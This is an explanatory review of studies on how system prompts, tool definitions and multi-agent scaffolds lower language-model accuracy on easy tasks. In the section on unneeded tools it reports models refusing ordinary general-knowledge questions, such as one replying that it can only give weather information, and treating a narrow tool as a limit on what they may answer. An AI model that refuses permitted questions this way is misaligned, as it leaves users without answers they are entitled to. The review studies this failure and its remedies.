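# Does added scaffolding hurt simple tasks? Performance regressions from system prompts, tools and multi-agent setups

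## What is scaffolding, and when does it count as hurting a simple task?

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and continues it piece by piece. Companies seldom offer customers the model alone. They add standing instructions, descriptions of tools, notes from earlier sessions, code that runs the model repeatedly, and sometimes more copies of the model assigned different roles. These additions make up the scaffold. The bare model is the same model given only the task.

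Much of the recent literature uses the word "harness" instead. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the equation "Agent = Model + Harness", where an agent is a system that acts as well as answers, and the harness is all the code and configuration outside the model. Some writers use "scaffold" for what a builder assembles before a run and "harness" for the software that executes the run. But Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that running systems keep reassembling the prepared material, so the two phases overlap. They divide the harness into eight components, several of which, such as limits on which files a program may access, can leave the text the model reads unchanged.

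A scaffold can hurt performance on a simple task in two ways. It adds to the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). It also adds steps between the question and the answer.

### One question, four set-ups

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, including "What is the capital of Australia?" The examples below use that question to show what each layer of scaffolding adds. The prompts are invented, but the types of scaffolding are standard.

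The bare model receives little more than the question, which chat models get inside a fixed template. In the example OpenAI publishes with openai-harmony, its formatting library for the gpt-oss models, the template supplies a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a reasoning level before a developer adds anything. This text doesn't distort a comparison as long as it is the same with and without scaffolding.

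Now a travel agency adopts the model and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message: "You are the assistant of a travel agency. Answer briefly. Never quote a fare you have not checked. Mention our tours where they fit." The model now receives four sentences unrelated to Canberra before the question. Real system prompts are much longer. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that builds its prompt from six modules: an identity, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the computer it runs on, behavioural rules and specialised skills.

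Next the agency adds a place-lookup tool. The model learns of the tool through a tool schema, a text that gives its name, purpose and arguments:

```
{"name": "place_lookup",
 "description": "Returns current data, such as population, for a named place.",
 "input_schema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"place": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["place"]}}
```

According to Anthropic's guide *Define tools*, the Claude API puts such schemas into a special system prompt. The prompt begins with a line telling the model that "you have access to a set of tools", followed by formatting instructions, the schemas and the developer's own prompt. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar arrangement, in which the definitions go into the system message and the customer pays for them as input. Each available tool therefore gives the model more text to read, even if the model never uses it.

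This text is a distractor for the Australian question because it is irrelevant to the task but can draw the model away from the answer. Paturi and colleagues chose questions that the tool could not answer even if the model tried it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a good harness as one that gives the model "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading" at each step. The schema above already falls slightly short of that standard, at least for this user.

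Suppose the model does use the tool. It writes a request in a fixed format, naming `place_lookup` and the argument "Australia". This protocol is called function calling, but as Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains, the model cannot run anything itself; outside code carries out the request and appends the result to the conversation. The model then rereads the whole conversation, including its request and the result. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the procedure to a loop of a few lines: call the model, return its text if it requested no tool, otherwise run the tools, append the results and repeat. The task now takes two model calls instead of one and can fail in new ways, such as through a malformed request or a misread result.

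The set-ups so far are single-agent systems, in which one model works in one context. A multi-agent system has several model instances that read one another's output. In the last set-up, an orchestrator, the instance that hands out the work, has one helper to find the answer and another to check it. The orchestrator reads its own instructions, a description of each helper and the user's question, then writes a task for each helper. In the agent software that Anthropic documents, a helper normally starts with a fresh context. The orchestrator passes it only the task string and receives only its final message.

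So the helpers never see the user's question unless the orchestrator copies it into the task string. If the string reads "Find Australia's main city", a helper may well follow it correctly and report Sydney. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, calls the general problem cascaded error. For instance, a weak retrieval agent can pass bad evidence to the agent that drafts the answer. When the orchestrator consults both helpers and then composes a reply, the system makes four model calls instead of one.

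### Why anyone builds these things

People build orchestrators for harder tasks than naming the capital of Australia. In Lambert's examples, a model whose training data ended last year cannot reliably name today's president without a search, and no model can tidy a downloads folder without a way to move files. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the system prompts of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to warning signs that hint at things the models used to do. Helper agents can work in parallel, and they keep the contents of dozens of files out of the main conversation.

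Scaffolding can be worth the extra time and money on hard tasks. Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which a model working alone took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken game, while the same model in a fuller multi-agent scaffold took six hours and $200 to produce a working one. But the same system receives both hard and easy requests. The travel agency installs tools because it needs live fares, and those tools are still present when its customers ask about capitals.

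### Simple for whom?

A simple task is one that the bare model already gets right nearly every time. Simplicity therefore depends on the model, and how hard people find a task is a poor guide to it. Paturi and colleagues first ran their 500 questions on six models with no tool available. The models answered correctly in 98.2% of 3,000 trials, ranging from 94.8% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 99.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), so the questions are simple for them. Without this check, a wrong answer in the presence of a tool might only show that the model could not answer the question even without the tool.

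Three older benchmarks recur in the experiments on scaffolds.

- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems told as short stories, each with a number for an answer.
- HotpotQA asks questions whose answers depend on facts from two separate Wikipedia articles.
- MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, from law to medicine, by multiple choice with four options, so that blind guessing scores 25%.

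Whether any of these is simple depends on the model. A small model may fail GSM8K problems that a large one almost always solves. The difficulty of HotpotQA also depends on whether the experimenter supplies the two articles with the question or leaves the model to find or recall them.

A regression is a fall in performance that a change causes, and here the change is the added scaffold. To measure it, run the same model on the same items twice and subtract:

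change = accuracy with the scaffold − accuracy without it

A negative number is a regression if the second run is a matched control, identical to the first except for the element under study. Removing the elements one at a time to see what each contributes is called an ablation. If the two systems use different amounts of compute, as one model and a team of four generally do, a fair test of the arrangement itself should also be compute-matched, with the same budget of tokens or other declared resources for both.

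The subtraction can mislead because it assumes the scoring rule is appropriate. In OpenAI's openai-harmony example, the developer instructs the model to always respond in riddles. A model that did so when asked for the capital of Australia would fail any grader that looks for the word "Canberra". The subtraction would show a regression, even though the model followed its instructions and could have given the answer.

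### Right answers at a higher price

Suppose now that the orchestrator and its helpers do return "Canberra". Accuracy is unchanged, but the answer costs more. The question is fewer than ten tokens long. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists 286 tokens for the special prompt that accompanies any tool on Claude Opus 5.5, excluding tool schemas. A tool for running shell commands adds 325. The standard set of browser tools brings the overhead to about 6,600 tokens, including the special prompt. At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, that overhead costs about 2.6 cents per question, or $26 per thousand questions. Caching, which lets the provider reuse text it has already processed, cuts the price of rereading to a twentieth on that model, so a busy service would pay far less.

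Whole architectures add even more tokens. Willison quotes figures Anthropic gave in June 2025, when agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Those ratios reflect the work people gave each kind of system, which was presumably harder than a simple factual question, so they do not measure how many tokens each would use on the same easy question.

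Extra tokens, money and waiting time are real losses, but they need different remedies from wrong answers, and a study that shows one doesn't necessarily show the other. This report therefore uses "regression" on its own to mean a drop in accuracy.

### Answers lost and answers gained

Adding a scaffold can cause a model to miss some questions it answered correctly without it (lost answers) and to correctly answer others it had missed (gained answers). The net change in accuracy is the number gained minus the number lost, divided by the total number of questions, so it doesn't show how many answers were gained or lost.

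GPT-OSS 20B, one of the models least affected in Paturi and colleagues' experiment, shows why the distinction is worth the trouble. Its accuracy went from 95.8% without the tool to 94.6% with it, a drop of 1.2 points, or six questions in 500. The item-by-item counts yield this:

| | Right with the tool | Wrong with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 465 | 14 |
| Wrong without the tool | 8 | 13 |

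Twenty-two answers changed, although the net loss was only six. If the model had gained six more correct answers, the net change would have been zero and a summary table would have made the tool look harmless, even though the model now got 14 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the experimenters ran each question once per condition and a model can answer differently on a second try. Separating chance from the tool's effect requires repeated runs and a paired statistical test.

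On simple tasks the two flows are badly matched from the start. A bare model that scores 98% has 2 points to gain and 98 to lose. At 50% the room is equal on both sides. To see what follows, let *a* be the bare model's accuracy, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the scaffold fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that the scaffold breaks. Then

change = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *b*

A scaffold that fixes half of all wrong answers and breaks only 2% of right ones can still hurt a simple task. If the bare model scores 40%, the scaffold adds about 29 points. If the bare model scores 98%, the scaffold gains 1 point from fixes and loses nearly 2 from new errors, so the score falls by about 1 point. To break even at 98%, it must fix wrong answers at 49 times the rate at which it breaks right ones. If it breaks more than about 2% of right answers, the score falls even if it fixes every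 wrong one.

Only experiments can show whether scaffolds actually break right answers, but this reasoning does mean that the same scaffold can produce real gains on a hard benchmark and still do damage on an easy one. An average over a mixture of tasks can hide that damage, because the large gains outweigh the small losses.

### Ten steps at 99%

The second way scaffolding can cause a regression is by adding steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a system that needs ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10). At the same rate per step, the four calls of the orchestrator and its helpers all succeed about 96% of the time, while a bare model that answers in one step succeeds 99% of the time. If each step is 99.9% reliable, the ten-step system also succeeds about 99% of the time.

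The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them, and neither is quite true of real systems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, argues that long runs do worse than a constant error rate would predict. It suggests that this is because most agents have little ability to notice and correct an early mistake, so later steps build on it. Short runs on familiar tasks may do better than the product of their steps' success rates. For example, an orchestrator that would have answered "Canberra" unaided has a fair chance of rejecting a helper's answer of "Sydney".

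## Do models answer easy questions worse when tools they do not need are available?

Some models answer easy questions worse when they have a tool they don't need. In the worst recorded case, a model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. The evidence comes from Paturi and colleagues, whose question about the capital of Australia was the example in the previous section. They gave each model the same easy questions with and without a tool that could not help, so any change in the score must come from the tool or from chance.

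Each of their ten domains has one tool and 50 pairs of questions. In the weather domain, for instance, the tool looks up current conditions. One question of a pair needs it ("What is the current weather in Paris?"). The other is on the same subject but calls only for general knowledge ("Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?"). Each general-knowledge question has a single checkable answer. The authors ran every model under four conditions:

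1. the tool question, with the tool available
2. the general-knowledge question, with no tool
3. the general-knowledge question, with the tool available
4. the general-knowledge question, with the tool available, after an exchange in which the model had already used the tool to answer the paired tool question

All models received the same wording and tool definitions, and the prompt contained no instruction on whether to use the tool. The regression is the drop from condition 2 to condition 3.

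Across the six models, accuracy on the general-knowledge questions was 98.2% without the tool and 63.5% with it. The models differed enormously:

| Model | No tool | Tool available | Change (points) | Trials in which the model called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | −76.0 | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | −56.8 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | −40.2 | 19.4% |
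| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | −34.2 | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | −1.2 | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | +0.4 | 16.0% |

General ability does not predict which models do worse when they have tools they don't need. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost about a third of its answers. GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none, though it is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B.

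Across all six models, 1,056 answers went from right to wrong when the tool was available, and only 16 went from wrong to right. Random variation between runs cannot produce a split like that when the models had missed just 55 questions without the tool. GPT-OSS 20B's small drop, however, may be due to chance. It had 14 losses and 8 gains, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time if the tool had no effect.

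### Failing without touching the tool

The models made many of their errors without calling the tool. Flash-Lite gave 383 wrong answers but called the tool only 39 times, so it made at least 344 errors without a call. By the same subtraction, Gemini 2.5 Flash made at least 106 such errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 42. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool in 380 of its 500 trials, so many of its errors may well have come from passing on useless tool output. Grok 4.1 Fast called the tool in 80 trials and still answered every question correctly.

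The wording of the failures suggests a different cause. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. On this reading, the model still has the knowledge it needs to answer correctly.

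The results by domain partly support them. Where the tool computed definite integrals (the area under a curve between two limits), the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals, which ask for a general formula. In geography the median was 38%. The authors observe that the losses were worst where the tool's function was closest to the question, as with the two types of integral. The unit-conversion domain fits this pattern less well. The question "How many metres are in one kilometre?" is very close to a unit converter's function, yet this domain had the highest median, 91%. It may be a special case, because a converter can answer that question, despite the authors' rule that the tool should be no help.

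An earlier successful tool call seems to have shown some models what the tool is for and entrenched the mistake in others. Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 38.0% to 65.2% and Flash-Lite from 23.4% to 39.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro fell by another 3.4 and 2.4 points. The models lost 1,056 correct answers when the tool was available. With the earlier call, they recovered 410 of these but lost another 232 that they had gotten right with the tool available. Some of the changes in both directions are presumably due to chance.

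It is unclear from the experiment why a model would behave like this, but the way developers score tool use may be one reason. Paturi and colleagues note that the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, gives credit for declining an irrelevant function whether or not the model could have answered the question directly. Flash-Lite would do very well by that standard, since it avoided the irrelevant tool in more than nine out of ten trials. A developer who trained a model to improve such a score could not tell from it that the model had also stopped answering.

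### Telling the model that the tool is not a limit

If models treat the tool as a restriction, telling them it isn't one should restore the answers. Paturi and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to the system prompt and repeating the whole experiment. They describe the instruction as one sentence, but it has four. It says that tools are optional and that their availability "does not limit your general knowledge". It also tells the model to use a tool only for questions that specifically require one, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge instead of refusing.

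| Model | General-knowledge questions, tool available: before → after | Tool questions: before → after | Tool use on tool questions: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 78.8% → 95.8% | 85.8% → 90.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 94.0% | 99.2% → 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 95.4% → 86.8% | 98.2% → 98.6% |
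| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 84.6% → 79.8% | 94.4% → 72.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% | 99.6% → 89.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B gained the most, 45.6 points. The average over the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the original loss. Flash-Lite still missed more than a third of the questions, though it had answered almost all of them correctly when no tool was available.

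This result fits the paper's interpretation. It is also evidence against the idea that the tool's text somehow blocks recall, since the instruction added more text and the model resumed answering. It doesn't prove the interpretation, because the instruction both corrects a possible misunderstanding about scope and tells the model to answer instead of refusing. Telling the model to answer would probably help whatever the reason for the refusals. Repeating the experiment with only that part of the instruction, and no mention of what tools are for, would show how much the explanation contributes.

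The instruction also had a price on questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B used the tool less often, and its accuracy there fell by 4.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 4.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.6. The authors attribute the cost to discouraged tool use, which suits GPT-OSS 20B but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which called the tool as often as before. Nor did every model pay. Flash-Lite gained 17 points on the tool questions and Llama 3.3 70B gained 52, so the average over the six models went up from 79.7% to 88.2%. Llama called the tool practically every time with and without the instruction, which means that the new text must have changed what it did with the results. (The next section takes up losses that occur after a tool call.)

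The figures for tool questions are the least reliable in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six tested models, graded all the answers, including its own, and it received only the question and the response. From these alone, it can confirm that Canberra is the capital of Australia but cannot check a reported temperature in Paris.

### How far the result reaches

The judge is a smaller concern for the general-knowledge questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was marking itself and two models from its own family, but all three did badly, so favouritism is very unlikely to have caused their losses. The more important limits are that each domain had only one tool and each question was run once per condition, without confidence intervals. A few domains also repeat questions. The 50 integration items, for example, contain 43 distinct general-knowledge questions. These limits don't cast doubt on the drops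 of 34 to 76 points, but they do make differences of two or three points unreliable. A product with 50 varied tools might look less like a single-purpose assistant than one with only a weather tool, and so might cause fewer refusals, but the experiment didn't test this.

All six models also date from 2025 or earlier. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing newer ones. They converted the steps of published solutions to several thousand competition mathematics problems into small Python tools, then gave models either the right tools for a problem, the right tools mixed with distractors, or distractors alone. In the distractors-only condition, the models saw five tools built for other problems in the same branch of mathematics. GPT-5 scored 99.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 98.9% and Claude 4.6 97.8%. The published comparison doesn't include these models' scores without tools,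 but even if each could solve every problem unaided, the distractors lowered accuracy by at most 1.0, 1.1 and 2.2 points, respectively. GPT-5 called a distractor in 0.3% of problems.

The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that newer models no longer have the problem seen in the earlier experiment, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers. A tool for factoring polynomials doesn't suggest an assistant with a narrow job the way a weather tool does. Choi and colleagues also had their models write a brief plan first, which may have made them more likely to attempt the task. Testing current models on the 500 general-knowledge questions would separate these explanations.

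### What a long tool list costs

Real products often connect many tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a set-up with five outside services and 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. GitHub's 35 tools account for about 26,000 of those tokens, and Slack's 11 tools account for about 21,000, or nearly 2,000 each. Adding Jira would take up another 17,000, and Anthropic reports seeing definitions reach 134,000 tokens internally.

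Tool schemas totalling 55,000 tokens are 2,750 times as long as a 20-token question. At the input price for Claude Opus 5.5 in the previous section, they would add 22 cents to the cost of the first question and about 1.1 cents to each later one that can reuse the cached text, while the question itself costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Tool lists vary a good deal in length, however. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of roughly 200 tokens per tool description, which would put 58 tools at fewer than 12,000 tokens.

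Loading schemas on demand can reduce this overhead. The model starts with a single search tool of about 500 tokens and retrieves the three to five definitions it needs, which add about 3,000 more. In Anthropic's example, this reduces the total context before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. For the question about Canberra, the model would not need to search, so its context would contain almost no tool text.

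### More tools on tasks that need one

Most controlled studies of whether long tool lists also make answers worse use tasks that a model cannot do without tools, such as looking up a company's overdue invoices. They measure whether surplus tools make it harder for the model to find and use the right one. Any regression they find is from a small scaffold to a larger one, so they provide little evidence about questions that need no tool.

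*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the study with the newest models. It tested 21 configurations, each a model with its provider and settings, on 36 families of office tasks that used invented accounting, email, file and calendar records. The task stayed the same while the number of visible tools grew from 8 to 128. The list always included the required tools, and the prompt explained how to recognise them. With 8 tools, 15 of the 21 configurations succeeded at least 93% of the time, so the tasks were easy for most of them once they had tools.

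Going from 8 to 128 tools lowered the success rate by an average of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 14.6). In matched pairs of runs, 472 went from success to failure and 101 went from failure to success. In these runs, the harness removed the surplus tools after the model first called a correct one. When the full list stayed in view throughout, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

Most of this loss came from a limit on response length rather than from confusion between tools. The harness allowed 1,024 tokens per response, and a response that reached the limit ended the run as a failure. For some providers, the limit covered the model's private reasoning as well as its visible output. With 128 tools, 411 runs ended this way, 391 of them before the model had called any tool. When Xu and colleagues reran the six worst-affected configurations with a limit sixteen times as high,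 the average loss shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7.

The effect varied by model, from no loss to more than 50 points. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on every task in the short-list baseline and lost nothing with 128 tools, whether or not the harness later removed the surplus ones. Claude Opus 5.5 also lost nothing. At the original token limit, GLM-5.3 lost 53.5 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 52.1. The limit doesn't explain every loss, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points although it almost never ran out of tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with the long list when the harness trimmed it after the first correct call, but lost 16.7 points when the list stayed in place.

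Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, found a similar divide among older models. Their 102 tasks in calendars, email and files each required a short chain of tool calls. With all 100 tools visible at every step, the models completed 83% of tasks and averaged 1.25 wrong tool calls and 24,569 tokens per task. When a program revealed only the one tool needed next, they completed 99% and averaged 2,405 tokens. Much of the difference in completion rate came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rose from 48% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way, but used 24,858 tokens per task with all the tools visible and 1,819 with only the needed one.

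The one-tool condition was easy for the model because a program had already chosen the tool, using what each tool required and produced to work out the shortest path to the goal. A cruder method, showing the five tools that best matched the task's keywords, lowered success to 61%, well below the result with all 100 tools, because such a list can leave out a tool that the task requires.

The same trade-off appears in an experiment by Repantis and colleagues, which tested only whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool from a short list. A search program ranked 370 tools for each of 120 requests. When the list always held five tools, the model chose correctly in 87.1% of the cases where the right one was present. When the length varied with the request and averaged 2.2 tools, it chose correctly in 93.1% of such cases. This gap is not clear evidence for short lists, because the two percentages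 cover different requests. The shorter lists contained the right tool less often, and the requests excluded for that reason were harder for the search program. Over all 120 requests, the model did slightly better with the lists of five, at 73.3% against 71.7%.

A fairer comparison uses the 78 requests for which the search program ranked the right tool first, so every list contained it. The model could not choose wrongly when it was shown only that tool. When it was shown four others as well, it chose correctly 94.9% of the time, making about four mistakes. The extra tools therefore caused a real but modest drop in accuracy. The experimenters did not allow the model to answer without a tool.

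Anthropic's own tests of on-demand loading support the same conclusion. On internal evaluations with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained far fewer points, but it had fewer errors left to fix. On-demand loading removed about half of Opus 4's errors and about two-fifths of Opus 4.5's. Anthropic reported these results in a product feature announcement and gave few details of the tests.

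### Number or resemblance?

Ten tools with nearly the same name could be harder to handle than a hundred unrelated ones. Anthropic lists wrong tool selection among the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. The experiments on list size don't show whether similarity matters more than number, because Xu and colleagues added only tools that closely resembled the right ones, differing in a single attribute such as region, and Babu and Iyer mixed near-duplicates with tools from unrelated fields.

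Choi and colleagues separately varied how closely the distractors resembled the right tools, using five grades. At the lowest grade the distractors came from another branch of mathematics, and at the highest their descriptions shared keywords with those of the right tools. The researchers started with the problems each model had solved using only the right tools, and measured the share it still solved once distractors were added. From the lowest grade to the highest, that share barely changed for GPT-4o-mini (90.0% to 89.6%), fell for Qwen 2.5 7B (94.3% to 86.9%) and rose for Llama 3 8B (66.1% to 73.0%). Resemblance had no consistent effect across these three small models. In the published comparison, the stronger models were given only five distractors of middling resemblance.

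On the fairly simple two-step problems in this study, GPT-4o-mini solved 88% with no tools. With the right tools plus 5 to 50 distractors, it solved between 88% and 96%, however similar the distractors were. Neither more distractors nor more similar ones seem to have hurt this model on easy mathematics, at least when the right tools were also available. Similar distractors did more damage on problems of five steps or more.

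### Deciding which tools to remove

A developer with a long list needs to know which tools are worth their place. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose a measure called marginal tool utility. It compares the chance of solving a task just after a tool call with the chance just before it:

marginal utility of call *i* = P(success given calls 1 to *i*) − P(success given calls 1 to *i* − 1)

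Estimating these probabilities would require many repeated runs, so GPT-5.4, used as a judge, classified only whether each call raised the chance of success. Each tool's score is its helpful calls minus its unhelpful ones.

They checked the scores by removing tools from GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25 software-repair tasks. The tasks were hard, and the models solved about a third of them. A tool for reading system logs scored +25 with GPT-5.3-Codex, while a chat archive scored −35 and an issue tracker −30. Removing the archive and the tracker changed the number of solved tasks from 8 to 9 for GPT-5.3-Codex and left it at 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing the log reader as well lowered the totals to 6 and 5, respectively. With so few tasks, these results show at most that the two low-scoring tools did not help.

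The measure scores only tool calls, so it misses any harm from a tool that the model never calls. This matters for easy questions because Flash-Lite made at least 344 of its 383 errors without calling the available tool. Only a comparison with the tool removed could have revealed the loss in those trials.

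## Where is accuracy lost when a model uses tools on problems it can solve alone?

Paturi and colleagues showed that a tool can hurt performance even when the model never calls it. In the experiments below, the tools are relevant to the task, as a calculator is to arithmetic, and most models do call them. On problems that models can solve alone, the resulting loss of accuracy ranges from zero to almost 50 points.

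In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. Each model first tried every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for that model if at least four of the eight answers were right. This is a looser standard than "nearly every time", but 13 of the 16 models averaged above 90% on their simple problems. The models then made eight more attempts with the option of using a Python interpreter to run code.

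The models used the tool an average of 0.93 times per simple problem, and their accuracy on those problems fell. The average drop was 3.3 points for models trained specifically to use tools, 6.8 for commercial and other leading models, and 14.5 for ordinary open models. Two Llama models account for most of the 14.5-point drop, and the other four in that group lost an average of 2.5 points.

| Model | Simple problems | Accuracy on them: no tool → tool | Calls per simple problem | Change on all 1,319 problems (points) |
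|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,260 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 0.10 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,276 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,205 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 0.09 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,123 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 0.86 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,137 | 96.4% → 79.7% | 0.68 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,274 | 99.2% → 97.6% | 0.56 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,092 | 88.6% → 39.4% | 0.70 | −43.2 |

The last column combines simple and hard problems, using the published subset sizes and scores, because the reported drops on simple problems are probably too large. The same eight tool-free runs seem to have been used both to select the simple problems and to calculate the tool-free score on them. If the model did well on a borderline problem by luck in those runs, it would tend to do worse in the next eight, even without a tool. Combining the two groups removes this bias but also mixes in the tool's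 real help on hard problems, so the true loss on simple problems presumably lies between the reported drop and the combined figure.

Some of the baselines also look wrong. Only 360 of the 1,319 problems counted as simple for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1,234 for the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B. Haiku's low count is more likely due to a fault in running or scoring the model than to an inability to do school arithmetic. The same may be true of Gemini 3 Pro, for which 196 problems counted as "complex".

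GLM-4.6's accuracy fell 5 points, although it called the interpreter in at most 9% of its runs. If the whole loss came from runs with a call, more than half of those runs would have had to go from right to wrong. It seems more likely that some of the loss came from runs without a call, as in the previous section.

### Why models call tools they don't need

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the surplus calls. The first is that models misjudge what they know. To test this, they estimated how reliably each model solved each problem by running it 1,024 times without tools. Models did not call the interpreter less on problems they solved more reliably. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time, although the first experiment recorded only 0.56 calls per simple problem for the same model. (A later section asks whether models can tell when they need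 a tool.)

The second explanation concerns training. Developers often train tool-using models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training favours those that earn a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, calls are free. The paper puts this as a condition for when a call pays:

P(right with the tool) − P(right without it) > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

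Here R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight training gives to cost. When λ is zero, even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call. During such training, Qwen 2.5 7B went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. A penalty of 0.05 per call, subtracted from the reward, cut the trained model's calls by about two-thirds and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. In a 32B model, the same penalty cut calls by 61% and accuracy rose slightly.

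The condition explains wasted calls better than wrong answers. A call that lowers the chance of success also lowers expected reward, even when λ is zero, so training on answers alone should discourage it. To explain the lost accuracy, we also need either the first explanation or a way for a call to damage reasoning that was going well. Zeng and colleagues suggest that calls add useless context, but their experiment does not isolate this effect.

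Many unnecessary tool calls may raise costs without reducing accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes "confirmatory" calls, in which a model works out the answer and then uses a tool to check it. The call lengthens the context, so every later step takes more compute. Runs that used more compute were less often correct, but the paper had no tool-free comparison, and hard problems would produce the same pattern.

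### From plain reasoning to a working calculator

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to locate the loss by adding the parts of tool use one at a time. They took 500 GSM8K problems and made four extra versions of each by inserting sentences that sound relevant but don't help. In a problem about Natalia selling hair clips, for example, another person sells clips elsewhere. Each model answered all 2,500 items under four conditions:

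1. Plain reasoning: the model works through the problem step by step, with no tool.
2. Function-calling format: the prompt takes the form used for tools, but there is still no tool.
3. Stub: the model can call a calculator, but the result is a placeholder that contains nothing useful.
4. Working tool: the calculator returns real results.

The differences between neighbouring conditions add up to the total change:

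accuracy(working tool) − accuracy(plain) = Δ<sub>format</sub> + Δ<sub>protocol</sub> + Δ<sub>tool</sub>

For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accuracy under the four conditions was 85.44%, 84.84%, 30.64% and 52.08%. The terms are therefore:

- Δ<sub>format</sub> = 84.84 − 85.44 = −0.60
- Δ<sub>protocol</sub> = 30.64 − 84.84 = −54.20
- Δ<sub>tool</sub> = 52.08 − 30.64 = +21.44

The sum is −33.36 points. Zhang and colleagues call the combined loss in accuracy from format and protocol the "tool-use tax". In their interpretation, the model loses far more correct answers because of the tool-calling procedure than it regains from the tool's results.

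The loss occurs even without distractors, although the paper presents it as a weakness to them. On the original problems, Qwen3-4B scored 91.00%, 85.80%, 34.40% and 51.20%, a net loss of 39.80 points from first to last. For the other two models, the loss on the original problems was also slightly larger than the average loss: 16.4 points against 15.6 for Qwen3-32B, and 17.8 against 14.1 for GPT-4.1 mini. Distractors narrowed the gap because they lowered scores for plain reasoning more than scores for tool use.

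The same procedure produced much smaller losses on 357 HotpotQA questions, again with five versions of each. The table gives all the terms in points. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's error counts, compare plain reasoning with the working tool item by item.

| | Format | Protocol, with stub | Working tool | Net | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 | 951 | 117 |
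| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 | 460 | 69 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1 mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 | 408 | 55 |
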